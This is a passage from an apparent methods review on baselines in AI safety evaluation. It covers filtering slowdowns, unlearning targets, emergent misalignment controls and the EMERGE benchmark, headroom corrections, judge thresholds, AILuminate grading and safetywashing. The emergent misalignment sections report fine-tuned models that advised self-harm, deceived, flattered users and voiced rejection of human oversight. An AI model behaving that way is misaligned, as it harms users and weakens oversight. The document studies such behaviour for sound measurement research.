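2. Plot both on logarithmic axes. The points lie close to a straight line, L = A × C^(−α), where α is the steepness of the line.
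3. Measure the medical loss of a filtered model, and use the line to find the computation at which an unfiltered model would have the same loss.
4. Divide the filtered model's computation by that amount. The result is the compute slowdown.

If L_f is the filtered model's loss and L_b is the loss of an unfiltered model trained with the same computation, these steps reduce to

slowdown = (L_f / L_b)^(1/α)

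Because α is small, modest differences in loss correspond to large slowdowns. With an invented but plausible α of 0.05, the exponent is 20. A loss 5% above the twin's then corresponds to a 2.7-fold slowdown, 20% above to 38-fold, and 50% above to about 3,300-fold.

For their largest models, which have 1.8 billion parameters, Rathi and Radford report a slowdown of about 30 times for document filtering and more than 7,000 times for token filtering that replaces medical tokens with placeholders. An unfiltered model would therefore need less than 1/7,000 of the training computation to predict medical text as well as the token-filtered one.

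#### How much of the 7,000 is extrapolation

The larger figure appears to lie outside the range of models Rathi and Radford trained, although the appendix describes the third step as interpolation. Their models ranged from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, with training data matched to model size. If tokens grow in proportion to parameters, computation grows with the square of model size, so the largest model used about 890 times as much computation as the smallest.

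By the same rule, a slowdown of 30 corresponds to an unfiltered model with about 330 million parameters, well inside the range. A slowdown of 7,000 corresponds to one with about 22 million, roughly a third of the size of the smallest model in the series. (These sizes are estimates from the published parameter counts.)

The main finding does not depend on the extrapolation. The largest token-filtered model predicted medical text worse than the smallest unfiltered one, so the slowdown is above 890 even without extending the line. Only the remaining factor of about 8 depends on the extension. The total would be about 5,000 if the line were 20% steeper below 61 million parameters, or about 12,000 if it were 20% shallower. "At least several hundred times, and probably several thousand" would be a safer summary than a single figure.

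#### What the slowdown leaves out

Loss may exaggerate the effect of token filtering. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that this metric favours methods that act directly on the training loss. A model that was never trained to predict medical words will give them low probabilities, even where it has learned some of the underlying knowledge. Rathi and Radford therefore also tested the largest models in other ways.

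On two medical exams, both kinds of filtering brought accuracy close to chance. The token-filtered models did somewhat worse on one exam, but the gap was nowhere near the 230-fold difference between the two slowdowns. Because scores were already near chance, a floor effect may hide much of that difference. Written answers left more room for a difference to show. Claude Sonnet 4, acting as judge, rated the token-filtered models' answers to common health questions as correct far less often than the unfiltered model's. The paper gives the factor as 10 in one place and up to 20 in another.

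The slowdown grew with model size for both kinds of filtering, so the figure of 7,000 does not apply to larger or smaller models. Rathi and Radford note that the trend could reverse if very capable models learn from the few relevant passages a filter misses.

The method's main advantage is that researchers can repeat the calculation on text the model should still understand, and so state benefits and harms in the same unit. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) does this for a training technique that confines unwanted knowledge to a removable part of the network. Compared with two strengths of ordinary filtering, the technique removed biology knowledge with less damage to other knowledge, but it needed more computation to reach the same loss on text the model should still understand.

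Converting Anthropic's prose scores to computation would also make them easier to interpret. Suppose the prose score is 0.95, the unfiltered model's loss is 3, and α is again 0.05. A 5% rise in perplexity adds 0.049 to the loss, which is equivalent to training with about 28% less computation. A developer might consider that a large reduction for a score so close to 1.

### The retrained model as a target in unlearning

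Research on machine unlearning uses the same pair of models, but the filtered twin becomes the target. Unlearning starts with a trained model and tries to remove the influence of part of its data, perhaps because of a privacy request or a copyright dispute. Ideally, the resulting model behaves as if it had never seen that data. *Causal Routing for Unlearning* (2026) calls a model retrained without the data the "golden reference point".

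Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers should use the word "unlearning" only when the goal is to match a model retrained without the deleted data. A model that refuses to answer questions about the deleted data may still have abilities that the data gave it. If the data taught it mathematics, proper unlearning should reduce its mathematical ability to that of the retrained model. Under this definition, some loss of ability is intended, whereas a study of the safety tax would count it as an unwanted side effect.

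Retraining a model without the data to be forgotten is seldom practical, because each deletion request would require another pretraining run and the original data or software may no longer be available. Benchmark designers avoid this by adding the data to be forgotten during fine-tuning, so that they only have to repeat that stage. According to *Unlearning What Matters* (2026), TOFU fine-tunes models on questions about fictitious authors and compares the unlearned models with ones that never saw the questions to be forgotten. *FAME* (2025) does the same with fictional actors and models of 1 and 3 billion parameters, and ranks unlearning methods by how close they come to the retrained model.

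When the unwanted data was part of pretraining, Yoon and colleagues suggest substitute baselines, such as a smaller retraining study or the strongest checkpoint from before the model trained on that data. They ask researchers to state what the substitute does and does not approximate. A starting checkpoint can therefore still serve as a baseline if the unwanted data arrived late enough.

Many evaluations have no such reference and treat lower scores as better. Yoon and colleagues give WMDP as an example, since researchers who use it for unlearning usually aim for low accuracy. That aim is wrong if the goal is to imitate a model that never saw the data, because the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* still scored about 34% on the harder multiple-choice questions. Circuit breaking, which disrupts a finished model's internal activity on harmful text, lowered multiple-choice scores more than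 filtering did. Those lower scores may be welcome as a safeguard, but they fall below the target for unlearning.

Some methods may also be unable to reach the target. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) considers two linear models trained on the same data in different orders. When both unlearn by gradient ascent, which increases their error on the data to be forgotten, their predictions diverge exponentially fast, so after enough steps at least one must be far from the retrained model.

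## Emergent misalignment, benign controls and corrections for headroom

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow task can change how it behaves on subjects the training didn't cover. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave harmful answers to some questions unrelated to programming. For example, it advised users to electrocute themselves and suggested violence as a way to make quick money. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. Other teams have since produced it by training on bad medical advice, wrong mathematics and many other kinds of data.

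An ordinary assistant almost never gives such answers, so comparing the fine-tuned model with the starting model is enough to show that the fine-tuning changed it. Other baselines are needed to tell whether the cause was the insecure code, the coding format or just the thousands of extra training examples.

### Two controls for insecure code

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (Giordani, 2025) recounts that Betley and colleagues used two benign controls, neither of which became broadly misaligned. One was a model fine-tuned on secure code. If coding data in general caused the misalignment, this model would have shown it too. But *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the secure and insecure datasets share fewer than 5% of their prompts, so the control is only loosely matched.

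The other control was trained on the same kind of insecure code, but the users in its training data requested it for teaching purposes. This model behaved well, which suggests that insecure code is not enough to cause the misalignment and that the apparent intent behind it matters. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports that such models write insecure code about as often as the misaligned ones, so a failure to learn the task does not explain the good behavior.

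The teaching control is not entirely clean. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Conditional misalignment* and tested the models in the standard way and with an educational cue in the prompt. The last two columns are recalculated from the published misalignment rates.

| Test | Insecure code | Teaching control | Difference, in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 35.8% | 0.6% | 35.2 | 60 |
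| With educational cue | 43.9% | 7.3% | 36.6 | 6 |

The cue reveals misalignment in the control that the standard test misses. But when GPT-4.1 rather than Claude wrote the training answers, the control's misalignment rate with the cue was only 0.05%, so the problem depends on how researchers build the control. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) concludes from such results that the control is "a graded quantity, not a floor".

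### Ratios from a rate near zero

In the table above, adding the cue hardly changes the difference between the two models, but it lowers the ratio from 60 to 6. Whenever the baseline is close to zero, small changes in it change the ratio a lot.

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, repeated the GPT-4o experiment and classified 7.5% of the insecure-code model's answers as misaligned, against 0.2% of the secure-code model's. With about 800 answers from each model, that is roughly 60 misaligned answers against 2. The ratio is 30, but one fewer misaligned answer from the control would make it 60, and one more would make it 20. A rough 95% interval runs from 7 to 120. The difference is about 7 percentage points, with an interval from 5 to 9. (Both intervals are calculated for this comparison and treat the answers as independent, although they come from only eight questions.)

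Ratios are less reliable on smaller tests. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) generates one answer to each of 72 questions, so a single misaligned answer gives a rate of 1.4%, and a ratio to a baseline with no misaligned answers is undefined.

False positives from the judge also shrink such ratios. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026), which studies misalignment caused by harmful text in the prompt, the judge caught 85.1% of the answers that people had marked as misaligned and wrongly flagged 1.1% of the rest. If a judge with those error rates scored two models with true misalignment rates of 7.5% and 0.2%, the measured rates would be about 7.4% and 1.3%. The ratio would fall from 37.5 to about 6, while the difference would fall only from 7.3 points to 6.1.

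#### When the secure-code model improves

Schreiber and Goldstein also tested the original GPT-4o on most of their tests, so their results allow both comparisons. Higher scores are better. The last two columns are in percentage points, recalculated from the published scores.

| Test | Start | Secure code | Insecure code | Insecure − start | Insecure − secure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 51.4% | 50.0% | 26.9% | −24.5 | −23.1 |
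| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 75.5% | 83.0% | 63.5% | −12.0 | −19.5 |
| Their own alignment test | 91.8% | 90.4% | 77.0% | −14.8 | −13.4 |
| Machiavelli (ethics under reward) | 84.6% | 80.8% | 66.9% | −17.7 | −13.9 |
| StrongReject (refusals) | 99.0% | 99.0% | 98.1% | −0.9 | −0.9 |

Four of the five rows look much the same from either baseline. TruthfulQA is the exception because training on secure code raised its score by 7.5 points. Its drop is the second largest when measured from the secure-code control, but only the fourth largest when measured from the starting model.

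The choice of baseline affects a correlation in the same paper even more. Across their open-weight models, those that started out better aligned lost more alignment during insecure-code training (r = −0.60), which Schreiber and Goldstein sum up as "the harder they fall". With the secure-code model as the baseline, the correlation is −0.15 and not significant. They acknowledge that well-aligned models may lose more alignment in any fine-tuning. The way the change is calculated may also contribute, because a model with a high starting score can drop further, and any random error in that score enters the change with the opposite sign.

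They also use the control during training. At each saved step, they compare the insecure-code model with a secure-code one and look for the last step without a significant difference. Stopping there kept 93% of the coding task on average in the runs that became misaligned. A non-significant difference may still be a real one that the test was too small to detect, so the checkpoints they call "safe" may already be somewhat misaligned.

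### EMERGE

Most studies of emergent misalignment report one overall rate from a few dozen questions or fewer. Domingues and colleagues built a benchmark, EMERGE, that measures eight behaviours separately with 3,202 test items, about 400 for each. The behaviours are:

- hallucination
- sycophancy, or agreeing with users who are wrong
- deception
- discrimination
- dangerous content
- abusive content
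- "anti-human" attitudes, such as rejecting human oversight
- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons

They fine-tuned eight open-weight models on each of thirteen datasets known to cause emergent misalignment, giving 104 combinations. For each dataset, they removed the test items on the same subject as the training data, because a model that gives bad medical advice after being trained on it has only learned its task. They also left out any behaviour with fewer than 100 items remaining. Each fine-tuned model and its instruction-tuned starting checkpoint then answered the same items, ten times each.

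Two judge models scored every answer from 0 to 100 for the behaviour and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for the behaviour, and the misalignment rate includes only answers that score above 50 for coherence. For dangerous, abusive, anti-human and CBRN items, a refusal counts as a good answer. For the other four behaviours, the rate excludes refusals because they give no answer to compare with the correct one.

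#### What the controls did

Twelve of the thirteen datasets have a benign control with the same prompts but good answers. The thirteenth, insecure code, has secure code as its control. The next table averages the results over models and datasets. It gives changes as shares of headroom, so 0 means no change from the starting checkpoint and 1 means every answer has become misaligned.

| Behaviour | Treated − start | Control − start | Treated − control |
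|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 0.429 | −0.114 | 0.543 |
| Discrimination | 0.236 | −0.007 | 0.243 |
| Anti-human attitudes | 0.232 | 0.002 | 0.230 |
| Hallucination | 0.254 | 0.029 | 0.225 |
| Abusive content | 0.213 | −0.001 | 0.214 |
| Dangerous content | 0.175 | −0.016 | 0.191 |
| Sycophancy | 0.127 | 0.000 | 0.126 |
| CBRN | 0.042 | −0.021 | 0.063 |
| Overall | 0.233 | −0.023 | 0.257 |

Fine-tuning on good answers to the same prompts barely changed most behaviours, so the misalignment comes from the bad answers, not from the prompts or the extra training. For seven of the eight behaviours, the choice of baseline makes little difference in absolute terms.

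The exception is deception, where the controls became less deceptive than their starting models, perhaps because training on correct answers teaches some honesty. Benign training can therefore have its own effect, so the 0.543 measures the gap between training on bad answers and training on good ones, while 0.429 is the change a developer would see in the deployed model.

One control, Ministral-3-14B trained on secure code, shifted by 0.275 overall, while no other control exceeded 0.090. Domingues and colleagues suspect that coding data in general caused part of this model's shift after training on insecure code, and the code dataset is the only one without matched prompts. They also write in one place that each control shares its treated model's random seed and in another that the seeds differ.

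#### Ability, coherence and refusal

A model that has become less capable can look misaligned, for example by getting facts wrong. EMERGE therefore tracks ability on three tests that need no judge, covering science questions, school mathematics and following instructions. On average, the treated models lost 1.4 points and the controls gained 0.1, too small a gap to account for the misalignment. But Ministral lost 6.7 points and also had the largest overall shift (0.565), so Domingues and colleagues warn that lost ability may explain part of its score.

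Coherence suffered more, with the share of coherent answers falling by 26.5 points for Qwen3-8B and 23.0 for Ministral. Their misalignment rates therefore come from a smaller and possibly unusual set of answers. When Domingues and colleagues used only items that had been scored both before and after fine-tuning, the results correlated perfectly with the originals. This supports the order of the results, but their sizes could still differ. Refusal rates changed much less, by 6.3 points at most.

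At the other end of the ranking, Gemma-4-31B shifted by 0.079 and Qwen3.8-27B by 0.001. These models may have resisted emergent misalignment, or they may hardly have learned from the training data. Two of the datasets train hallucination and sycophancy directly, so shifts in those behaviors can help distinguish the two explanations. After hallucination training, hallucination shifted by 0.995 in Ministral, 0.010 in Gemma-4-31B and 0.000 in Qwen3.8-27B. After sycophancy training, sycophancy shifted by 0.053 in Gemma-4-31B and −0.001 in Qwen3.8-27B. These results come from only 23 and 71 questions, but they suggest that the two models' low susceptibility is partly due to learning little from fine-tuning. Domingues and colleagues offer a possible reason for Qwen3.8-27B's result, which is that its unusual architecture let LoRA reach the attention weights in only 16 of its 64 layers.

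#### One training run per combination

Domingues and colleagues trained each model once on each dataset, so their intervals cover the choice of test items but not chance differences between training runs. In the middle of the ranking, Qwen3-8B has an overall shift of 0.236 and Gemma-3-12B has 0.220. If repeated runs of a single combination varied with a standard deviation of just 0.04, the difference between two thirteen-dataset averages would have a standard error of 0.016, as large as this gap. (The calculation is not from the paper and assumes independent runs.)

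Schreiber and Goldstein's repeated runs suggest that variation of this size is likely. The difference between secure and insecure training for Llama-3.1-70B was 0.99 on a 10-point scale with one seed and 2.06 with another. Only two of their twelve open-weight models showed a significant effect with both seeds, and three showed it with just one. Llama-3.1-70B was one of those three, but its weaker result narrowly missed significance, with a p-value of 0.051.

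Even the intervals that Domingues and colleagues do report need some care, because for six of the eight models, the published interval for hallucination does not contain the published estimate.

### Dividing by the room above

EMERGE states each change as

(rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

The behaviours start at very different rates, so some have far less room to rise. Before fine-tuning, the models were deceptive in 40% to 70% of the scored answers but showed anti-human attitudes in less than 1%.

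When a rate rises, the result is the net share of previously acceptable answers that became misaligned. The formula is the same as the correction for guessing on a multiple-choice test, with the starting rate in place of chance. It compares two behaviours fairly if fine-tuning makes some share of the acceptable answers misaligned and leaves the misaligned ones unchanged. That assumption is reasonable, but the data cannot confirm it.

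The smallest headroom in the study is 0.297, for deception in Gemma-4-31B. Dividing by it multiplies both the change and its sampling error by about 3.4. The model's deception rate rose by 12.3 points on average, and its reported shift is 0.425.

The results for Ministral show how much the correction can change a comparison. The log-odds and the rates after fine-tuning are recalculated from published averages.

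| Ministral-3-14B | Before | After | Rise in points | Share of headroom | Rise in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 30.5% | 81.0% | 50.5 | 0.730 | 2.27 |
| Deception | 57.8% | 85.1% | 27.3 | 0.641 | 1.43 |
| Dangerous content | 9.7% | 67.8% | 58.1 | 0.643 | 2.98 |
| Abusive content | 1.8% | 65.1% | 63.3 | 0.644 | 4.62 |

Deception, dangerous content and abusive content changed by nearly the same share of their headroom, although abusive content rose by more than twice as many points as deception. Hallucination changed most as a share of headroom but ranked third of the four in points.

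#### Where the ranking changes

Domingues and colleagues print the plain differences in an appendix, so readers can check what the correction does. With the correction, deception is the largest shift in every model except Ministral. Its rank among the eight behaviours often drops without it:

| Model | Deception's rank by headroom | Deception's rank in points | Largest rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|
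| Ministral-3-14B | 5th | 7th | Abusive content |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1st | 6th | Anti-human attitudes |
| Qwen3-8B | 1st | 4th | Anti-human attitudes |
| Qwen3-32B | 1st | 5th | Anti-human attitudes |

In the three Gemma models, deception ranks first with or without the correction, and Qwen3.8-27B barely changed. Averaged over all eight models, deception leads by a wide margin on the corrected scale but ranks fourth in points, at 20.7, while anti-human attitudes rank first at 23.2. These ranks and averages are recalculated from the published tables. The paper's emphasis on deception as the most consistent shift therefore depends a good deal on the correction, though the paper warns readers about deception's high starting rates.

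The ranking of the models is more robust, since averaging the eight plain differences for each model gives the same order as the published one. Domingues and colleagues also checked how far the behaviours rise and fall together, and found almost the same result with plain differences as with corrected ones.

#### Falling rates

The formula divides by the gap between the starting rate and 100%, even when the rate falls. If Gemma-4-31B's deception rate fell from 70.3% to 60.3%, the score would be −0.34, although only 14% of the deception would have been removed. A fall to zero would score −2.37, whereas increases can only score between 0 and 1. Eliminating a behaviour that starts at 1% would score −0.01.

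Improvements therefore count heavily for common behaviours and hardly at all for rare ones. This affects the controls more than the treated models, because the controls' rates fell more often. The −0.114 for deception looks like the largest improvement by far partly because deception had the highest starting rate, which gave it the most room to fall and the smallest divisor. Dividing falls by the starting rate would keep every score between −1 and 1, but it would put rises and falls on different scales. If a behaviour rose by 5 points on one dataset and fell by 5 on another, its scores would not average zero unless it had started at 50%.

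### Comparisons that depend on the scale

An invented example shows the problem without the details of EMERGE. Suppose fine-tuning raises deception from 70.3% to 80% and abusive content from 1% to 10%.

| Scale | Deception | Abusive content |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in points | 9.7 | 9.0 |
| Share of headroom | 0.33 | 0.09 |
| Rise in log-odds | 0.52 | 2.40 |

Deception and abusive content changed by nearly the same number of percentage points. Relative to headroom, deception changed more than three times as much as abusive content, but in log-odds, abusive content changed more than four times as much as deception. More data would not settle which measure is right, because all three rows describe the same four rates.

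In statistics, an interaction occurs when the effect of one variable depends on another, as when fine-tuning affects one behaviour more than another. Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, warned psychologists about interactions in response probabilities, such as the chance of remembering a word. Loftus argued that a probability is interesting only as a measure of something underlying it, such as the strength of a memory, so researchers have to specify how the two are related before they can interpret the result. If the relation is curved, equal changes in memory strength can produce unequal changes in probability. Some interactions can be made to disappear by suitably transforming the scale, and later writers call these removable.

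Baines and colleagues used a difference-in-differences to test whether fine-tuning brings out the effect of documents. This measure is also an interaction, so its size, and sometimes its sign, can depend on whether the calculation uses percentage points or log-odds.

#### What no rescaling can change

Some conclusions, such as the direction of a change, hold on every scale that keeps higher rates above lower ones. If one behaviour becomes more common and another less common, they move in opposite directions on any such scale.

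The size of two rises can sometimes be compared as well. Suppose behaviour A rises from a₀ to a₁ and behaviour B from b₀ to b₁. If A starts no higher than B and ends no lower, then for any increasing function f

f(a₁) − f(a₀) ≥ f(b₁) − f(b₀)

because the first term on the left is at least as large as the one on the right, and the term subtracted from it is no larger. In other words, A's range contains B's. In Ministral, dangerous content went from 9.7% to 67.8% and sycophancy from 20.4% to 56.3%, so dangerous content rose more on any common scale. Abusive content (1.8% to 65.1%) and deception (57.8% to 85.1%) overlap without either containing the other, and some increasing function will favour each of them. The invented example has the same problem, because its two ranges do not even touch.

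A treated model and a matched control start from the same checkpoint, so the one that ends with the higher rate has also risen more, or fallen less, on any scale. This makes "bad answers caused more deception than good answers did" a safer conclusion than "bad answers affected deception more than abuse".

This guarantee covers single rates but not averages of several. Suppose a treated model is misaligned on 10% of one test and 60% of another, and its control on 30% of both. The treated model looks worse by average rate, 35% against 30%, but the control looks worse by average log-odds, −0.85 against −0.90. Overall scores such as EMERGE's average many rates, so their rankings can depend on the scale, although the order of EMERGE's eight models did not change.

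### Judges, thresholds and questions

The rates used in all these calculations also depend on how researchers score the answers. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on two odd but harmless datasets. One contained unpopular tastes in art and music, and the other contained ordinary questions with factual answers about things like manure and stool samples. They scored the same answers in several ways. The last column is calculated from the published rates.

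| Judge and rule | Unpopular tastes | Stool and manure | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, below 30 | 3.7% | 3.2% | 0.6 |
| GPT-4o mini, 30 or below | 9.6% | 6.8% | 2.8 |
| GPT-4o mini, weighted score | 5.9% | 4.5% | 1.4 |
| GPT-5 mini, below 30 | 8.0% | 5.2% | 2.8 |
| GPT-5 mini, 30 or below | 12.9% | 7.2% | 5.7 |

The first dataset gives worse results than the second under every scoring rule, but the difference between the two datasets varies tenfold depending on the rule. Subtracting a control's rate therefore does not remove the effect of the scoring rule.

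The treatment of a score of exactly 30 matters so much because judges often give that score. For a model trained on legal data, the misalignment rate was 26.9% if a score of 30 counted as aligned and 42.0% if it counted as misaligned. Researchers can avoid this problem by averaging all the possible scores, weighted by the probability that the judge gives each one, instead of taking the judge's most likely score. The average is rarely a whole number, and with this method the legal model's rate was 32.7% under either rule. EMERGE scores answers this way.

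The misalignment rate also depends on whether incoherent answers are included in the total. Gupta and colleagues generated 1,200 answers from each model and counted only the coherent ones. For the unpopular tastes, 54 of 918 coherent answers were misaligned, or 5.9%. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* keeps incoherent answers in the total and counts them as not misaligned, which would make the rate 4.5%. Keeping them in avoids comparing two models on different selections of answers, but it has the drawback already seen with VibeThinker's unfinished answers.

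Misalignment rates of about 5% after training on harmless data are close to some published rates for harmful data, including 4.0% in an earlier study of insecure code. Gupta and colleagues therefore propose harmless but unusual data as a baseline. Domingues and colleagues list the same two datasets among those reported to cause emergent misalignment. The same dataset can thus be a control or a treatment, depending on the question. Training on odd tastes is a good control for testing whether harmful content is necessary, but it should not be assumed to have no effect.

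Part of the apparent misalignment after harmless training may come from the test. In *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment*, Hao and Andrews (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on several ordinary datasets and found misalignment with the standard evaluation method. After reading the answers, they concluded that the method overestimates emergent misalignment because it counts several kinds of response that do not fit the concept.

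#### Stable order, unstable size

*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) reports how the cutoff for misalignment affected results from 75 training runs, whose answers were scored from 0 to 100. Misalignment fell in at least 96% of runs at every cutoff tested, but raising the cutoff from 20 to 40 increased the average fall from 1.6 points to 6.7. The direction of the result could have changed too, because each cutoff counts a different set of answers as misaligned.

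EMERGE has a similar pattern. Domingues and colleagues tried fifteen combinations of misalignment and coherence cutoffs, and the order of the models never changed by more than one swap between neighbours. The two judges also ranked all eight models in the same order.

The choice of questions has a larger effect. Betley and colleagues selected eight questions because they showed interesting behaviour. Schreiber and Goldstein note that the misalignment rate in the original study was 20% on these questions and 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance. Averaged over models in EMERGE, training on insecure code produced no misaligned answers to the eight questions but shifted discrimination by 0.18. According to Domingues and colleagues, Dickson reported in 2025 that the required response format also strongly affects the misalignment rate.

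EMERGE's two judges agreed with each other more than with a human annotator, so their agreement doesn't show that they are accurate. Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, was 0.80 between the judges but only about 0.6 between the judges and the annotator. On deception, where the headroom correction matters most, the two judges' kappas with the annotator were 0.44 and 0.36. Figures for single behaviours are rough because the check used only about 22 human-labeled answers per behaviour.

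## Comparing safety gains across benchmarks and developers

Someone choosing between finished products from different developers rarely has a starting checkpoint or a matched control. Companies keep most of those models private, and a control built for one company's product would not suit another's. The baseline therefore has to come from outside the training run. It may be a pair of rival models, the general trend in capability, or the developer's previous release, and any of these can change while the model under test stays the same.

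### Grades set by rival models

Latif and colleagues used AILuminate's prompts to compare checkpoints of Olmo 3, but the benchmark's main purpose is to grade finished systems. Ghosh, Frase and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate*, introduced it as an industry standard covering 12 categories of hazard, such as violent crime, hate and unqualified medical or legal advice. MLCommons, the industry consortium behind it, sends each system single prompts, and a set of evaluator models decides which responses break the rules. The grade depends mainly on how many violating responses the system gives compared with a reference system:

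| Grade | Violating responses |
|---|---|
| Poor | More than 3 times the reference |
| Fair | More than 1.5 times the reference |
| Good | 0.5 to 1.5 times the reference |
| Very Good | Less than 0.5 times the reference |
| Excellent | Under 0.1% of all responses |

MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* combines the two safest "accessible" systems, meaning open-weight models with fewer than 15 billion parameters, as its reference. Of the 15 systems listed, four earned Very Good, eight Good, two Fair and one Poor. None earned Excellent, the only grade with an absolute limit.

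Suppose the reference gives violating responses to 2% of prompts and another system does so for 1.2%. The ratio is 0.6, so the system is graded Good. If newer small models bring the reference down to 0.7%, the ratio rises to 1.7 and the same system, still at 1.2%, is graded Fair. A buyer who compared the two grades would wrongly conclude that the system had become less safe.

With a fixed reference, by contrast, most systems end up with Very Good if every developer improves, and the grades no longer separate them. MLCommons seems to have kept its reference fixed so far. In June 2026, it still listed version 1.0 of the safety benchmark with the same scale and mentioned no new reference. But updating the reference would eventually make Very Good impossible to earn, because once the reference's rate falls to 0.2%, any system with less than half that rate is below 0.1% and therefore Excellent.

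Readers can't work out the reference's rate from the grades, but they can infer that it is probably not a simple average of the two safest accessible systems. Gemma 2 9B is the only accessible system with a Very Good, so it should be one of the two, and its rate is less than half the reference's. For a simple average, the other system's rate would have to be more than 1.5 times the reference's, which is only Fair. But the second-safest system should have a Good, since Llama 3.1 8B and Phi 3.5 Mini, which are also accessible, both earned one. MLCommons may combine the two systems differently, or may have picked them using an earlier test. Publishing the reference's rate next to the grades would settle this and let readers convert a grade back into a number of harmful answers.

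The ratio is also less precise than a five-step scale makes it seem. The official test has 12,000 prompts, so rates of 1.2% and 2% mean 144 and 240 violating responses. A rough 95% interval for the ratio of 0.6 is 0.49 to 0.74, and its lower end falls just inside Very Good. MLCommons also grades each hazard separately, and with about 1,000 prompts per hazard, the same rates would give an interval of 0.29 to 1.23. These intervals are calculated for the invented example and ignore errors by the evaluator models. MLCommons warns of substantial uncertainty and adds that a good grade means low risk compared with the accessible models of the time, not an absence of risk.

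A grade applies to the whole system tested, including any filters around the model. Mistral Large received a grade of Fair on its own and Good with a filter on its output, so the Fair grade is the relevant one for a buyer who plans to use the model without a filter.

MLCommons has a draft benchmark for jailbreaks, which are attacks meant to make a system break its safety rules. It uses a different baseline, the same system's score without the attack. This isolates the effect of the attack but leaves out how safe the system was to begin with. If attacks raise one system's violation rate from 2% to 12% and another's from 30% to 35%, the second system's rate rises less, but it still gives almost three times as many violating responses under attack.

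### The capability trend as a baseline

More capable models tend to do better on many tests at once, including some that researchers call safety tests. A developer could therefore train a larger model and present the ordinary gain as progress on safety. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, use the title's term for this practice and propose a way to find the benchmarks that allow it:

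1. Collect the scores of many models on a set of capability benchmarks. For chat models, they used 26 models and 12 benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense.
2. Rescale each benchmark so that the models' scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
3. Find the weighted combination of benchmarks on which the models differ most, called the first principal component. A model's value on it is its capability score. Among the chat models, this single number accounted for 70.8% of the variation in the scores.
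4. Rank the models by capability score and again by a safety benchmark, and measure how well the two rankings agree. This is Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for the same order, 0 for no relation and −1 for the reverse order.

Scores on two popular tests of alignment with human preferences correlated closely with capability. The correlation was 0.79 for MT-Bench, in which a language model grades answers to 80 conversation questions, and 0.62 for Chatbot Arena, in which users vote between two anonymous models. Correlations with training computation were almost the same, at 0.80 and 0.62. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another. Among pretrained models, MT-Bench's correlation with capability was lower, at 0.64.

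Ren and colleagues count a correlation with capability below 0.40 as low, but 26 models are too few to estimate a benchmark's correlation precisely. A rough 95% interval, which is not in the paper and treats the models as independent, runs from 0.57 to 0.90 for MT-Bench and from 0.30 to 0.82 for Chatbot Arena. The models come from a handful of families, so the true uncertainty is larger. Both tests also measure how much people like a model's answers, and people like correct answers, so a correlation with capability is unsurprising. It would be more worrying in a test of refusals or deception.

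They recommend that the creators of new safety benchmarks report this correlation. The check is easy and useful, provided that readers don't take a low value as proof of quality, because a benchmark that measured only noise would also have a correlation near zero.

The main objection to using the method more widely is that a correlation across models does not show what one intervention did. For example, Huang and colleagues' DirectRefusal training made s1.1-32B far safer while its accuracy fell sharply. A rise in capability cannot explain that safety gain, even if the harmfulness test correlates strongly with capability across other models.

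To judge a single intervention against the trend, researchers would have to fit a line through the results of many models and measure how far the intervention's result is from it. Suppose each extra unit of capability usually comes with 5 more points on a safety test, and a training step raises capability by 1 unit and safety by 12 points. The trend predicts 5 of those points, leaving 7 unexplained. But the models used to fit the line also differ in developer and in how much safety training they received. If the companies with the largest models also do the most safety training, the line's slope will include some of that training's effect as well as the effect of capability, a problem that a matched control avoids.

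Later work has not settled how capability and safety are related. Ulurmak and Kurban surveyed 373 studies up to mid-2026 and still describe the relationship as "under-characterized", partly because developers use different attacks, judges and numbers of attempts. In their comparison of ten models, they report capability, safe behaviour and public disclosure separately instead of combining them into one score.

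### Three ways to combine unlike tests

Anyone who wants one overall result from several benchmarks has to decide how much a point on each is worth. Averaging the raw scores treats a rise from 97% to 99% on one test as equal to a rise from 60% to 62% on another. The most common alternative is the **z-score**, the rescaling in the second step of Ren and colleagues' method:

z = (model's score − mean of all models' scores) / standard deviation of all models' scores

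A simpler alternative is to rank the models on each test and average the ranks. The table below uses invented numbers for the share of safe responses from models A, B and C on two tests, X and Y, and then adds a fourth model, D. Higher z-scores and lower ranks are better.

| Model | Test X | Test Y | Plain average | Average z-score | Average rank | z-score with D | Rank with D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
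| A | 99% | 60% | 79.5% | 0.00 | 2.0 | −0.27 | 2.5 |
| B | 98% | 80% | 89.0% | 0.61 | 1.5 | 1.05 | 1.5 |
| C | 97% | 70% | 83.5% | −0.61 | 2.5 | 0.34 | 2.5 |
| D | 60% | 65% | 62.5% | – | – | −1.12 | 3.5 |

B comes first by every method, but the order of A and C depends on the scale. C has the higher plain average. A has the higher z-score, because A, B and C have such similar scores on test X that A's 2-point lead there counts as much as 20 points on test Y. Adding D widens the spread of scores on test X and puts C ahead of A by z-score, although neither model has changed. A also leads C by average rank, but adding D makes them tie.

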